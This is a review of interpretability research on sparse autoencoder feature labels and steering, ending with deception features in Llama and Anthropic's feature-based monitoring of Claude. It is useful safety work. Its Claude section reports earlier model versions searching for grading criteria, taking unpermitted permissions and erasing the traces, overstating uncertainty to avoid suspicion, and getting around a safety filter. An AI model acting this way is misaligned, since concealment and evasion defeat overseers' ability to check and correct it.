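| 0 | 87.5% | 1.00 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1000 | 0.0% | 0.16 | 0.0% |

Subtracting the feature and adding it both made disclaimers rarer. If the feature simply produced disclaimers, adding it should have made them more common or left them near their ceiling. At +500 the model wrote in a contemplative voice, for example "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". Introspective words rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words.

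A drop at high steering strength doesn't always mean that a feature has a second effect. A feature labelled with metaphysical questions also seemed to reverse at +1000, where philosophical words nearly vanished, but 88.9% of those answers were broken text. With a feature for humans creating art, philosophical words became more common as the strength increased, from none of the answers at −1000 to half without steering and 98.6% at +500.

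The disclaimer feature has a milder version of the same problem. The usual automatic checks for very short answers, a word repeated six times in a row, or a long run of one character flagged none of the 96 answers at +500. Yet only 12 were intact, and most recycled the same phrases. The contemplative voice is real, but on Qwen it is fluent in only a minority of answers.

A cleaner case is a Gemma 2 2B feature labelled with disclaimers and comparisons between AI and humans. When the researchers subtracted it at strength 200, the share of answers written mainly as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, while variety stayed at 0.98. Disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%. Most answers therefore had both the "we" voice and a disclaimer, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen overstate the result when they describe the voice as replacing the disclaimer. The label would lead a reader to expect fewer disclaimers but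 not the change of voice, so it is incomplete rather than wrong.

The Qwen label may also have been a poor one. When the researchers gave the feature's four top examples to two runs of Claude Opus 4.7, both described introspective reflection and neither mentioned disclaimers. A contemplative voice is roughly what one would expect from turning up such a feature. The steering strengths were also extreme. The largest gap in average activation between introspective and practical answers, for any feature in this dictionary, was about 32, so a strength of 500 is probably far outside the feature's ordinary range. At such strengths, steering can work through pathways that are dormant in normal runs.

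### A search through 50 features

To see whether such switches are common, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen with each of the 50 top-ranked features at five strengths and collected 12,000 answers. They decided in advance to count a feature as switching if its typical words became much rarer at some strength while the text passed the usual checks and stayed fairly predictable to the unsteered model. One feature met these criteria, and its answers were strings of words separated by commas.

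The rule also missed the disclaimer feature, partly because the unsteered model predicted the contemplative text poorly, with a loss per token 6.8 times the normal level. Loss is a bad test of coherence here because it is low for repetitive text and high for a fluent change of voice.

A second search ranked the results by how far the vocabulary had shifted, and language model judges rejected all of the top ten as broken text. The disclaimer feature at +500 had the second-largest shift, so it was apparently one of the ten.

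Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen decline to estimate how common switches are. They argue that Qwen's text breaks down at the strengths needed to change its voice, so there were no fluent switches to find. That seems right, but it leaves the Gemma feature as the only clean example.

### Subtracting three features at once

The second kind of row tests whether features that seem harmless to subtract one at a time are also harmless to subtract together. The researchers combined the disclaimer feature with one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder about the cosmos. Subtracting any one of them at strength 500 did not damage recipes or instructions for changing a tyre. Subtracting all three turned some of these answers into templates filled with invented codes, including a tomato soup recipe that listed its level as "Beginner (Vc. 100+)".

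Three edits are larger than one, so part of the damage could come from size alone. The decoder directions have cosine similarities of −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, so their sum has length

$$\sqrt{3 + 2\,(-0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)} \approx 1.91$$

Subtracting all three at 500 therefore moves the residual stream by about 955. The researchers compared this with single directions at 1000 and with other sets of three features that were active on practical answers.

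| Edit | Answers with invented codes | Broken by the usual checks |
|---|---|---|
| The three features, −500 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.2% |
| The philosophy feature alone, −1000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 4.4% |
| 50 random directions, −1000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 8.5% |
| Five other sets of three features, −500 | 0 of 360 (0%) | 8.3% to 54.2% |

The invented codes are much more common with these three features than with random directions, and most of the six random hits were false alarms, such as an ordinary abbreviation in brackets. But the test for codes matches patterns like "Vc. 100+", so it seems to have been written to catch this one kind of failure. By the usual checks, the random directions and the other sets of features broke more answers, so the control shows only that these three features cause an unusual kind of damage.

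Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features are jointly necessary for writing with real content. The experiment doesn't establish this, because subtracting a fixed 500 is different from removing a feature. They chose features that are more active on introspective answers than on recipes, so on a recipe the subtraction probably goes far past the point where the features contribute nothing. Setting all three to zero would better test whether the model needs them.

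The replications suggest that the size of the edit explains part of the effect. In Gemma, adding three features at strength 200 broke 58.3% of the answers to practical prompts, while random directions that made an equally large change broke 1.7%. Adding the top feature alone broke none at strength 200 but 38.9% at 400, where the change was slightly larger than that from all three features at 200. In Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting three features broke 20.8% of such answers, subtracting one feature by an equal total amount broke 12.5%, and random directions broke none. The difference between 20.8% and 12.5% could easily be chance, since each figure comes from 24 answers. Still, an engineer who tested each of the three features alone at the planned strength would have found them all safe, and could still have damaged the model by subtracting them together.

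### Removing one feature in many contexts

Strength isn't the only thing that can change a feature's effect. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, held the intervention fixed and varied the prompt. They removed one feature at a time from Gemma 2 2B, at whatever activation it naturally had, and recorded how every logit changed. For a feature $k$ in context $c$, the change is

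$$\Delta_k^{(c)} = \phi^{(c)}\left(\hat{x} - f_k(x)\,d_k\right) - \phi^{(c)}(\hat{x})$$

$\phi^{(c)}$ is the rest of the model, which turns the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ into logits. Removing the feature always moves the residual stream along the same line, the decoder direction $d_k$. But the later layers combine that movement with the rest of the prompt, so the effect on the logits can vary.

The researchers collected up to 64 such changes per feature and measured how well they agreed, using the average cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts:

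$$C_k = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} \cos\left(\Delta_k^{(a)},\, \Delta_k^{(b)}\right)$$

If $C_k$ is at least 0.8 and the changes pass a check for being nearly one-dimensional, the feature has one consistent effect. Otherwise, further tests check whether the changes point both ways along one line, form a few separate groups, or vary within a small number of dimensions. Changes that spread over many dimensions count as diffuse. Some features fit none of these descriptions.

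Hoang and colleagues expected the consistency of a feature's effect across prompts to depend on what the feature is for. A *value-like* feature carries a fixed piece of information, such as Paris being in France, so removing it should have similar effects in many prompts. A *pointer-like* feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains. If it helps the model copy a word, removing it should lower the logit of "apple" in one prompt and of "car" in another, and those two changes are at right angles.

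They found value-like candidates by learning which features to swap between prompts about two cities to change the city's country but not its other attributes. For pointer-like candidates, they took features that were active on at least 90% of the examples in each of four tasks, such as repeating a random sequence of words or applying a made-up rule. Translation, one of the four tasks, is a mixed case because it also requires vocabulary the model already knows. Removing nine of the pointer-like features together cut accuracy on one word-matching task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average.

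The table covers three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 features. It leaves out value-like features with too few usable contexts, and counts a pointer-like feature once for each task it appears in.

| Shape of the effects | Pointer-like, all SAEs | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Both ways along one line, or a few groups | 0 | 12 | 11 | 3 |
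| A few dimensions | 3 | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| No supported shape | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
| Total | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

Effects with one consistent direction were rare in both groups, at 1.3% of pointer-like cases and 0.2% of value-like ones. Effects that varied within a few dimensions appeared in 14% to 36% of value-like features, depending on the SAE, but in only about 1% of pointer-like ones. This supports the expected difference between the groups, although the data did not support any particular shape of effect for more than half of all features.

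The result overstates the problem for steering, because the measure gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight. Suppose removing a feature always lowers the logit of "France" by 1 and also shifts 10,000 other logits up or down by 0.02, in a pattern that is unrelated between prompts. The change on each prompt has a squared length of $1 + 10{,}000 \times 0.02^2 = 5$, and the changes on two prompts share only the "France" part, so their cosine similarity is about $1/5 = 0.2$. This feature would fail the test for a consistent direction, even though someone who named it "France" could rely on its main effect.

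The value-like group is also very broad. For the ReLU SAE, it originally contained 12,900 features, nearly a fifth of the dictionary, and it is hard to believe that so many are specifically about which country a city is in. Hoang and colleagues didn't test any labels, so they can't say whether the features with consistent effects also had better names. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026), a related paper, studies whether simple statistics of a feature, such as which other features fire alongside it, can predict how consistent its steering effect will be. Reliable predictions would let people avoid unstable features without steering with each one.

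### Describing features by what they change

If names based on when a feature fires don't predict its effects, one remedy is to base the names on the effects. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of doing this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. The first uses the logit lens to list the 50 tokens a feature promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most, then has GPT-4o mini describe them. The second turns the feature up on 32 random text snippets and uses the tokens whose logits change most on average. Unlike Arad and colleagues' output score, these methods are meant to describe what the promoted tokens have in common.

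Each description was tested in two ways. In the input test, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, a judge read three sets of steered text, one from the feature and two from random features, and had to pick the set that matched the description. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

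The output test checks whether a description can be used to identify its feature's effect among three choices. For SAE features from Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, ordinary descriptions based on top-activating examples passed this test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for descriptions based on the logit lens. Ordinary descriptions usually did better on the input test, and combining the methods generally gave the best results on both. Even the best combinations passed the output test only about 66% of the time for residual stream features, though Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this test fairly noisy.

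They also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input one, and for another 23% the two described different aspects of the feature that made sense together. One feature in this last group fires on text about business and competition and promotes words about war. Together, its descriptions suggest that it helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but neither description suggests this alone. For the remaining 13%, the two descriptions had no clear connection.

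Output descriptions can also help with features that have no name because nobody has seen them fire. The researchers used these descriptions to write new prompts for supposedly dead features in Gemma's residual stream, and 62% of the features fired on at least one prompt.

But an output description can hide variation just as an ordinary label does. The logit lens ignores the prompt altogether, and the second method averages over prompts. If the changes in $n$ contexts all have length 1 and an average cosine similarity of $C$, their average has length

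$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\,C}{n}}$$

With 32 contexts, this is 0.90 when $C$ is 0.8, but only 0.18 when $C$ is 0. Averaging therefore summarizes a consistent feature well but loses most of the effect of one that copies different words in different prompts. The researchers also didn't distinguish between concepts that a feature promotes and those it suppresses, which matters when deciding whether to turn the feature up or down.

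### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, go further and question whether every feature should be named in words. Looking only at weights, they use the encoder vector and the model's input embeddings to list the tokens that should activate a feature, and the logit lens to list the tokens it promotes. They call a feature *semantic* if the top ten tokens in such a list are similar in spelling and in what they mean to the model, and if the list's scores are concentrated on a few tokens.

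Judged by the output list, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models were semantic, as were 21% of those in Llama 3.1 8B. These shares depend heavily on the cutoffs, and for Gemma 2 9B the share ranged from 50% with loose cutoffs to 10% with strict ones. The spelling requirement would also tend to reject a feature that promotes the names of capital cities, even though such a feature would be easy to name, so the figures are better read as the share of features tied to a particular word and its variants.

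To check the output lists, Liu and Deng removed each semantic feature on the text where it fired most strongly. The logit of the feature's top token typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a non-semantic feature of similar size at the same place changed that logit by about 0.1 or less. This comparison favours the semantic features because the token came from their own lists, but removing semantic features also changed the model's overall predictions much more. The test used only one prompt per feature, so the effect may differ on other prompts.

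The weights also show roles that a list of words can't describe. Liu and Deng multiplied each decoder vector by the matrices that the next layer uses to decide which earlier tokens to attend to. In Gemma 2 9B, 54% of features were "query specialists", which would direct over 95% of their attention to ten other features in at least one attention head. The share was under 10% in Llama. These shares come from a simulation in which all the features in the dictionary compete for attention, whereas only a small fraction are active on any real token. But when the researchers removed query specialists from real runs, attention typically shifted at least 43 times as much as when they removed comparable features.

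A feature that directs attention could easily have different effects in different prompts, because its effect on the output depends on the text it directs attention to. This would help explain why pointer-like features have diffuse effects, though neither study tested whether the two groups overlap.

### Whether one name can fit a changing effect

A feature with a diffuse effect can still have a single name. "Copies the word that followed this phrase earlier" could be right in every prompt, even though the feature promotes a different word each time. But a diffuse effect rules out a name that consists of the words the feature promotes, and probably also rules out using one fixed direction to control what the model copies. The feature for "trade war" needs a name with two parts, one for when it fires and one for what it then promotes.

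It is harder for a name to describe how a feature's effect changes with strength. "Introspective reflection" arguably covers both the disclaimers and the contemplative voice of the Qwen feature, but only because it is vaguer. An engineer who wants an assistant to mention more often that it is an AI might turn this feature up because of its original label, but at +500 that would have cut disclaimers from 87.5% of answers to 34.4%. The engineer could not have predicted this from the broader name either, and would have had to try several strengths and read the answers.

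## Features named for deception in Llama and Claude

A label such as "deception" doesn't make clear whether a feature fires on text about deception or on text in which the model itself is deceiving someone. For example, a model that continues a novel about a con artist may write many lies, but it is writing fiction rather than deceiving anyone. Labels usually come from ordinary text like this, but people who search for "deception" mostly want to know about the model's own conduct. *Scaling Monosemanticity* offered some evidence that features can affect that conduct, since clamping a secrecy feature made Claude 3 Sonnet plan a lie, but this was one selected example. Researchers have since used deception features in Llama to try to stop lies and to judge whether a model is sincere about itself, and Anthropic has used them to monitor Claude during training.

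### A game that rewards lying

To see which features are active during a lie, researchers need prompts on which a model reliably lies. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) adapts the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to secret teams and one is a hidden leader. The model reads an invented transcript of the earlier rounds, in which it is the leader of the Fascist team. The other players now demand to know which team it is on. A rule forbids lying, but the next president can pardon anyone who breaks it. The model will probably lose if it admits its role, but it may win if it claims to be a Liberal.

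All 38 models tested lied at least once. So did all six that played a version with snails and slugs instead of Liberals and Fascists, and lying continued with teams such as "Day" and "Night". The behaviour therefore doesn't depend on the political words. But the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and we can't infer much about how often a model lies from whether it lied at least once. A model that lied in 5% of games would have a 79% chance of lying at least once in 30 games.

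Bluffing is also a normal move in this kind of game. A false "I am a Liberal" is meant to mislead the other players, so it is fair to call it deception, but a feature that tracks lying to a user could reasonably stay inactive.

### Silent features in Gemma, failed steering in Llama

The researchers first looked at labelled features from Gemma Scope while a small Gemma model played a shortened version of the game. They expected the features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" to fire, but all four were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. The four were also inactive on selected examples from an earlier experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader, acted on inside information and hid it.

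The failure to fire is stronger evidence against some of these names than others. There is no reason to expect a feature for misinformation in the news to fire on a claim about a board game. The two features whose labels begin with "deception" are a fairer test, and they missed most of what their labels seemed to cover. Those labels may still be accurate for text that describes betrayal, but a sentence like "I am a Liberal" contains no words about deception and is a lie only because of something many lines earlier.

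For steering, DeLeeuw and colleagues switched to Llama 3.3 70B and an online dashboard run by Goodfire, an interpretability company. They searched the feature labels for deception and adjusted more than 100 features, apparently one at a time, to settings from −1 to +1. These included one labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". None of the adjustments stopped the lying, and the model still said "I am a Snail" when it was the leader of the slugs. Turning down a feature for bananas and related concepts did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

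DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels may be wrong, or that lying may depend on computations spread over many features. Their results don't distinguish between these explanations. The inactive features were in Gemma and the failed steering was in Llama, so the results don't show whether the Llama features were active during the lies. Removing them would have changed nothing if they were inactive. Even if they were active, other features could have carried the same information, as the "short" feature did for words starting with S.

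The comparison with bananas is also weaker than it looks. The banana test measures whether a word appears in the output, so the feature only has to make a few tokens less likely. The equivalent test for deception would measure whether the model stops *writing about* deception, and the deception features might well pass it. A better comparison would be another behaviour that a single feature is known to control.

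Small samples limit the steering result too. Even if the researchers had collected ten answers for each feature and all ten were lies, that would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a feature that made the model honest a quarter of the time. Because they worked through a dashboard, they judged each setting by the text it produced, which doesn't show how close the model came to giving a different answer. The result also depends on how Goodfire's software turns a setting of −1 into a change in the activations. DeLeeuw and colleagues rightly call their findings preliminary. The findings are decent evidence that searching feature labels won't readily turn up a feature that turns lying on or off, but only weak evidence about any particular feature.

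### Separating trades from refusals

The same paper has a more positive result, which relies on patterns over many features instead of on labels. The researchers wrote 149 insider-trading prompts and sorted Llama 70B's responses into those that made the illegal trade, those that found it without making it, and everything else, which they counted as refusal. They then ranked features by the gap between their average activations in the first and last groups:

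$$\left|\,\bar{f}_i(\text{trade}) - \bar{f}_i(\text{refusal})\,\right|$$

The two groups formed separate clusters on maps that place similar activation patterns close together, for both the 70B model and a smaller 8B one. DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that unlabelled activations may help assess risk where labelled features fail.

However, the features that differed most in the 8B model have these labels:

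- quantity fields in structured data
- securities market regulation
- financial trading transactions
- trade execution code patterns

One would expect this if one group of responses contains orders to buy shares and the other explains why the model won't place them. A person could tell the groups apart by reading them. The ranking probably reflects the form of the response more than its ethics, as with the reasoning features that Ma and colleagues studied.

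One could make a stricter comparison by running the same game transcript twice, once with the model as a real Liberal and once as the secret leader, and comparing activations on the words "I am a Liberal". The statement would be true only in the first case. Some features would still differ because the prompts assign different roles, but the wording of the answer could not explain the difference.

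### Reports of experience in the same model

A month later, *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) reported that deception features had a very large effect in the same model. The researchers studied what makes language models say they have experiences. Their main prompt, which doesn't mention consciousness, tells the model to focus on its own focusing and to keep feeding its output back into its input. The researchers then ask what the direct subjective experience is, if any. Six of the seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models they tested described an experience in 96% to 100% of trials, and the seventh did in 66%. Apart from Claude 4 Opus, the models almost never did so after control prompts about Roman history or ideas of consciousness, or with no opening prompt. Claude 4 Opus reported experience in every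 trial with no opening prompt.

These reports might be role-play. To test this, Berg and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B with features that Goodfire had labeled as related to deception and role-play, and asked it, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" They report results for six individual features, at settings between −0.6 and +0.6 with ten samples each. Turning down any of the six raised the rate of "yes" answers, and turning it up lowered the rate. In the main test, they picked two to four of the features at random for each trial and adjusted them together. They also steered the model with these features on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

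| Test on Llama 3.3 70B | Features turned down | Features turned up |
|---|---|---|
| Says it is conscious, after the self-referential prompt | 96% of 50 trials | 16% of 50 trials |
| Says it is conscious, after the control prompts | 0% | 0% |
| Score on TruthfulQA | 0.44 | 0.20 |

Berg and colleagues argue that if the models' claims to have experiences were role-play, turning up features for role-play and deception should have produced more such claims, but it produced fewer. They write that, taken at face value, this implies that models may be role-playing when they *deny* having experiences. They don't claim that current models are conscious, and they say that the reports could be a sophisticated simulation.

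### How much the argument takes from the labels

The effect on the answers is far too large to be due to chance. But it is evidence about sincerity only if "deception" accurately describes what the features do to the output. If the same features had been labeled "formal tone", nobody would take these results as evidence about sincerity.

A surprising result of this kind can have two explanations. Either the model's denials are insincere, or the labels are a poor guide to what the features do. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that the labels do or don't describe the features' effects. Suppose also that if they do, the chance of seeing fewer claims after turning the features up is 10%, because few people expected the denials to be the insincere part. If they don't, the direction of the effect is arbitrary and the chance is 50%. After seeing the result, the probability that the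 labels are right is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{6}$$

These inputs are invented, and someone who already suspected the denials would choose a figure higher than 10%. But results on AxBench give no reason to start with much more confidence in the labels. One of the six labels, which describes "instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature", seems to imply the opposite of the feature's effect. A model that conceals being an AI should presumably say that it *is* conscious, but turning this feature up made the model say that it isn't.

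TruthfulQA was meant as an independent check on the labels, and the results give them some support. In 28 of the 29 question categories that allowed a comparison, the model scored higher with the features turned down, so the features do more than change how the model talks about itself. Berg and colleagues suggest that the features may lie on a general axis of honesty.

The comparison doesn't support that reading. A score of 0.44 against 0.20 doesn't show whether turning the features down made the model more truthful or turning them up made it worse. Almost any edit that damages a model will make it answer fewer questions correctly. TruthfulQA also mostly measures whether a model repeats popular errors, and repeating an error isn't necessarily lying. The main analysis compares only the same features turned down and turned up. The obvious control is to steer with random features, or with features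 for unrelated topics, at the same strengths. If those also lowered the score, the change would be no evidence about deception.

Even a genuine honesty feature would not be enough to show that a model lies when it denies being conscious. A model can answer truthfully about history because its training data contains the facts. For a denial of consciousness to be a lie, the model would need some information about whether it is conscious. Berg and colleagues themselves raise the related possibility that models imitate the way people describe their experiences without representing this as role-play. In that case, a role-play feature would be inactive, and its inactivity would prove nothing.

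They also consider whether turning the features down might simply loosen the training that makes commercial models deny being conscious. They reply that steering the features produced no claims of consciousness after the control prompts and had little effect on responses to requests for violent, sexual or otherwise disfavoured content. Both should have changed if the steering had weakened the training in general.

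This is a good reply to the idea that the steering made the model say "yes" to everything, but a fixed push can have very different visible effects depending on where the model starts. It is easier to see this in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In log-odds, a rate of 96% is 3.18 and a rate of 16% is −1.66. The midpoint is 0.76, so the steering could be moving the answer by about 2.42 in each direction. Suppose the model starts at −8 after a control prompt because it almost always denies being conscious. The same push would bring it to −5.58, a rate of 0.4%, and there would be an 83% chance of seeing no claims of consciousness in 50 trials. Steering that is equally strong on both prompts could therefore have a visible effect on only one. The missing effect on violent or sexual content might have the same explanation if the model's answers there are equally one-sided.

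### How both Llama results can be correct

DeLeeuw and colleagues found that steering Llama 3.3 70B with features named for deception didn't change whether it lied, but Berg and colleagues found that steering it with such features changed its answers a great deal. Both groups used Goodfire's features, including one labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". This was probably the same feature in both studies, although Ronge and colleagues found that different features can share a label.

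Both results could hold if the model's answers start from different log-odds in the two experiments. Suppose the rewards in the game make the model lie 99.97% of the time, a log-odds of 8. A push of 2.42 towards honesty lowers this to 99.6%, a change too small to notice in a few dozen games. After the self-referential prompt, the odds are close to even, so the same push changes most of the answers. The two procedures also differed. Berg and colleagues' largest test moved several features together, while DeLeeuw and colleagues used more extreme settings, outside the range that Berg and colleagues describe as the most stable.

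Alternatively, the features may have little to do with honesty. They might affect how the model talks about itself as a character, which would matter for a question about consciousness but hardly at all for a claim to be a snail. The difference on TruthfulQA is evidence against this, but it is weak without a control.

Together, the two results make it hard to believe that these features give strong control over honesty in general. If they did, turning them down should have produced at least some confessions. To decide between the remaining explanations, one could turn down several deception features together and record the probabilities of "Snail" and "Slug" as the model answers, instead of only the word it writes. A change in log-odds similar to the one on the consciousness question, and larger than random features produce, would support Berg and colleagues' idea of a general axis. No change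 would suggest that their features affect something narrower than what they are named for.

### Watching for concealment in Claude

A feature used for monitoring only has to pick out transcripts worth reading, a less demanding use than in either Llama study. Anthropic used features this way in April 2026 for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, a long report on the model's abilities and risks. The features came from an SAE at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

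Anthropic started from a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, cheating on the training reward, distress, and awareness of being tested. For each concept, an automated pipeline wrote pairs of texts and used contrastive selection to find features. The researchers added features they had noticed while reading individual transcripts. They then sampled transcripts from training at intervals and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. They considered a transcript worth a closer look if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set.

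This threshold flags many harmless transcripts by design. If someone monitored 50 features and their false alarms were unrelated, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would exceed the threshold on at least one:

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the pipeline dropped groups in which a feature had fired for a harmless reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a liar in it. Because a feature named for deception can fire when deception is only the topic, Anthropic checked the transcripts rather than trusting the label. People read the most worrying groups. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that this review revealed, but it never trained the model directly on the features' activations.

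The method found real misconduct. A feature for strategic manipulation fired while the model searched for the criteria that would be used to grade its work. In two rare cases, the model broke a rule and then covered it up. In one, it used a workaround to get permissions it wasn't supposed to have, and features for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions fired while it removed the traces. In the other, it came across an answer by accident, used it, and overstated its uncertainty to avoid suspicion. No worrying feature was active during the search that exposed the answer, which suggests the exposure was accidental. Features for avoiding suspicion became active later, when the model disguised what it knew. All of this comes from earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic has not seen such cover-ups in the final one.

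These cases show that deception features can fire when a model deceives someone, which the Gemma features mostly failed to do. They don't show how often the features miss deception, because reviewers never saw transcripts on which no monitored feature fired. The model's own words also revealed part of the cover-ups. In the first, it called its plan "sneaky", and in the second, it wrote that its answer should look "tight but not implausibly tight". A feature that responds to such phrases would be useful for flagging deception, but someone reading the transcript would notice the same phrases.

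In a more informative case, the text contained no such clue. A safety filter had blocked a risky setting, and the model planned to leave it out and have the user add it later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired as the model wrote a comment that mentioned none of these. But other evidence indicated that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the model getting around a check, rather than a belief that doing so was wrong, which seems reasonable. If so, someone who took "policy violation" as a sign that the model knew it was doing wrong would have been mistaken, even though the name was accurate.

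### When turning a feature up stops the behaviour

Anthropic lists two ways of testing whether an internal representation affects behaviour. In some cases it used gradient attribution to find the features that mattered most to an output. It also steered earlier versions of the model with SAE features, *emotion vectors* (derived from stories about characters who feel a given emotion) and *persona vectors* (derived from prompting the model to take on different personalities). The next table gives the main named examples.

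| Name | When it was active in ordinary runs | What steering did |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic manipulation; concealed or deceptive actions (SAE features) | During the search for grading criteria and the cover-ups | No result reported under these names |
| Unsafe and risky code (SAE feature) | While the model searched for credentials it hadn't been given | Turning it up or down reduced the searching |
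| Peaceful, relaxed (emotion vectors) | More active before destructive actions | Turning them up made destructive actions more common |
| Frustration, paranoia (emotion vectors) | Less active before destructive actions | Turning them up made destructive actions rarer |
| Perfectionist, cautious, analytical (persona vectors) | Less active before destructive actions | Turning them up made destructive actions rarer |

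So the evidence about concealment is that the features fired at the right moments, which counts as association on the ladder that Joshi and colleagues use. The interventions concern other behaviours. For destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, Anthropic tested a large panel that included SAE features chosen for their interpretations. It reports reliable effects for three groups: positive emotions, negative emotions, and personas related to rigour.

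Turning up the "peaceful" emotion vector makes an agent more destructive, though an engineer might well expect the opposite. Anthropic found that calm made the model less likely to stop and deliberate before acting, while frustration and paranoia made it more likely to. The names make sense once one knows this, but one couldn't predict the effects from the names alone.

The "unsafe and risky code" feature is odder because turning it either down or up could reduce the bad behaviour. When the researchers turned it down, the model never considered looking for the credentials and did the task by ordinary means. When they turned it up, the model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad behaviour more common, and refusals took over at higher strengths. This differs from the earlier result in which a feature for insecure code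 made Claude 3 Sonnet write a program with a security flaw. It also differs from the result for Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's disclaimer feature, since here the reversal came well before the text became incoherent.

Anthropic explains this by saying that such features represent both the forbidden act and the fact that it is bad. On this account, a small increase evokes the act, and a large one triggers the model's training to refuse. As evidence, Anthropic reports that the ten emotion vectors closest to the feature's direction were all negative and intense, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. However, the cosine similarity was only 0.13, so such an emotion vector accounts for less than 2% of the direction's squared length ($0.13^2 \approx 0.017$). The similarity is probably above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it is only modest evidence for the explanation,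 and weaker than the refusals themselves.

If the explanation is right, a high activation is ambiguous for a monitor, since it could come before a violation or a refusal. The explanation also suggests another reading of the consciousness result in Llama. Turning up "deception" might make the model less likely to say anything that could be false, including that it has experiences. That wouldn't easily account for the lower TruthfulQA score, so it is at best a partial explanation.

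An auditor cannot assume that a feature tested once will keep its effect. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during training. It also found no clear relationship between a feature's effect under steering and how much its activity rose or fell during training.

### Text descriptions as a second source

Besides using feature names, Anthropic trained an earlier version of the model to take the activation vector at a single token and describe its content in ordinary sentences. One description from the first cover-up read "cleanup to avoid detection". These descriptions can give much more information than a label, and they don't depend on whether an SAE learned the right feature.

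Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how the method works. It uses two copies of the model. The first, the *activation verbalizer* (AV), turns an activation $h$ into a text $t$. The second, the *activation reconstructor* (AR), sees only the text and tries to recover the activation:

$$t = \text{AV}(h), \qquad \hat{h} = \text{AR}(t)$$

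Reinforcement learning trains the two together to make $\hat{h}$ as close as possible to $h$. The text takes the place of an SAE's list of active features. Leaving something important out of the description should worsen the reconstruction, so training rewards the AV for including it.

Nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithful or even readable descriptions, so the two copies could in principle come to use wording that the AR interprets differently from how a person would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report, however, that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to the descriptions did better than those without. Anthropic warns that the AV's descriptions can contain made-up details, so the company gives weight to a concept only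 when it appears in them consistently, preferably at several tokens.

Agreement between a feature's name and a description is useful because the two tend to be wrong for different reasons. A feature can have a bad label because its top examples were unrepresentative, as with the coffee feature that fired on "coffin". The AV doesn't receive the label, so that error shouldn't carry over to its description. But the AV is a copy of a capable language model, so it may guess part of the description by inferring from the surrounding content what a model in that position would plausibly be thinking. Because both methods read the same activations, their agreement supports the claim that the model represents concealment, but it doesn't show that the representation caused the act.

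Anthropic tested for *evaluation awareness*, meaning signs that the model takes a situation to be a test. To check for false alarms, it compared staged audits with transcripts of real use inside the company. The signs appeared in 7.6% of the model's turns in the audits, mostly in the AV's descriptions rather than the model's own words, but in only 7 of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) in the real transcripts. An AV that reported these signs indiscriminately would not produce such a gap. However, a separate probe for the same concept agreed only weakly with the AV, and it isn't clear which is right when they differ.

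To test whether this awareness affected behaviour, the researchers steered against three vectors related to it and, as controls, against several vectors built from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety. Steering against the three related vectors made the model behave somewhat worse in the audits, mainly by cooperating more with misuse. The controls had weaker effects or no clear effect. These vectors weren't SAE features, but the same design would have suited the consciousness experiment well.

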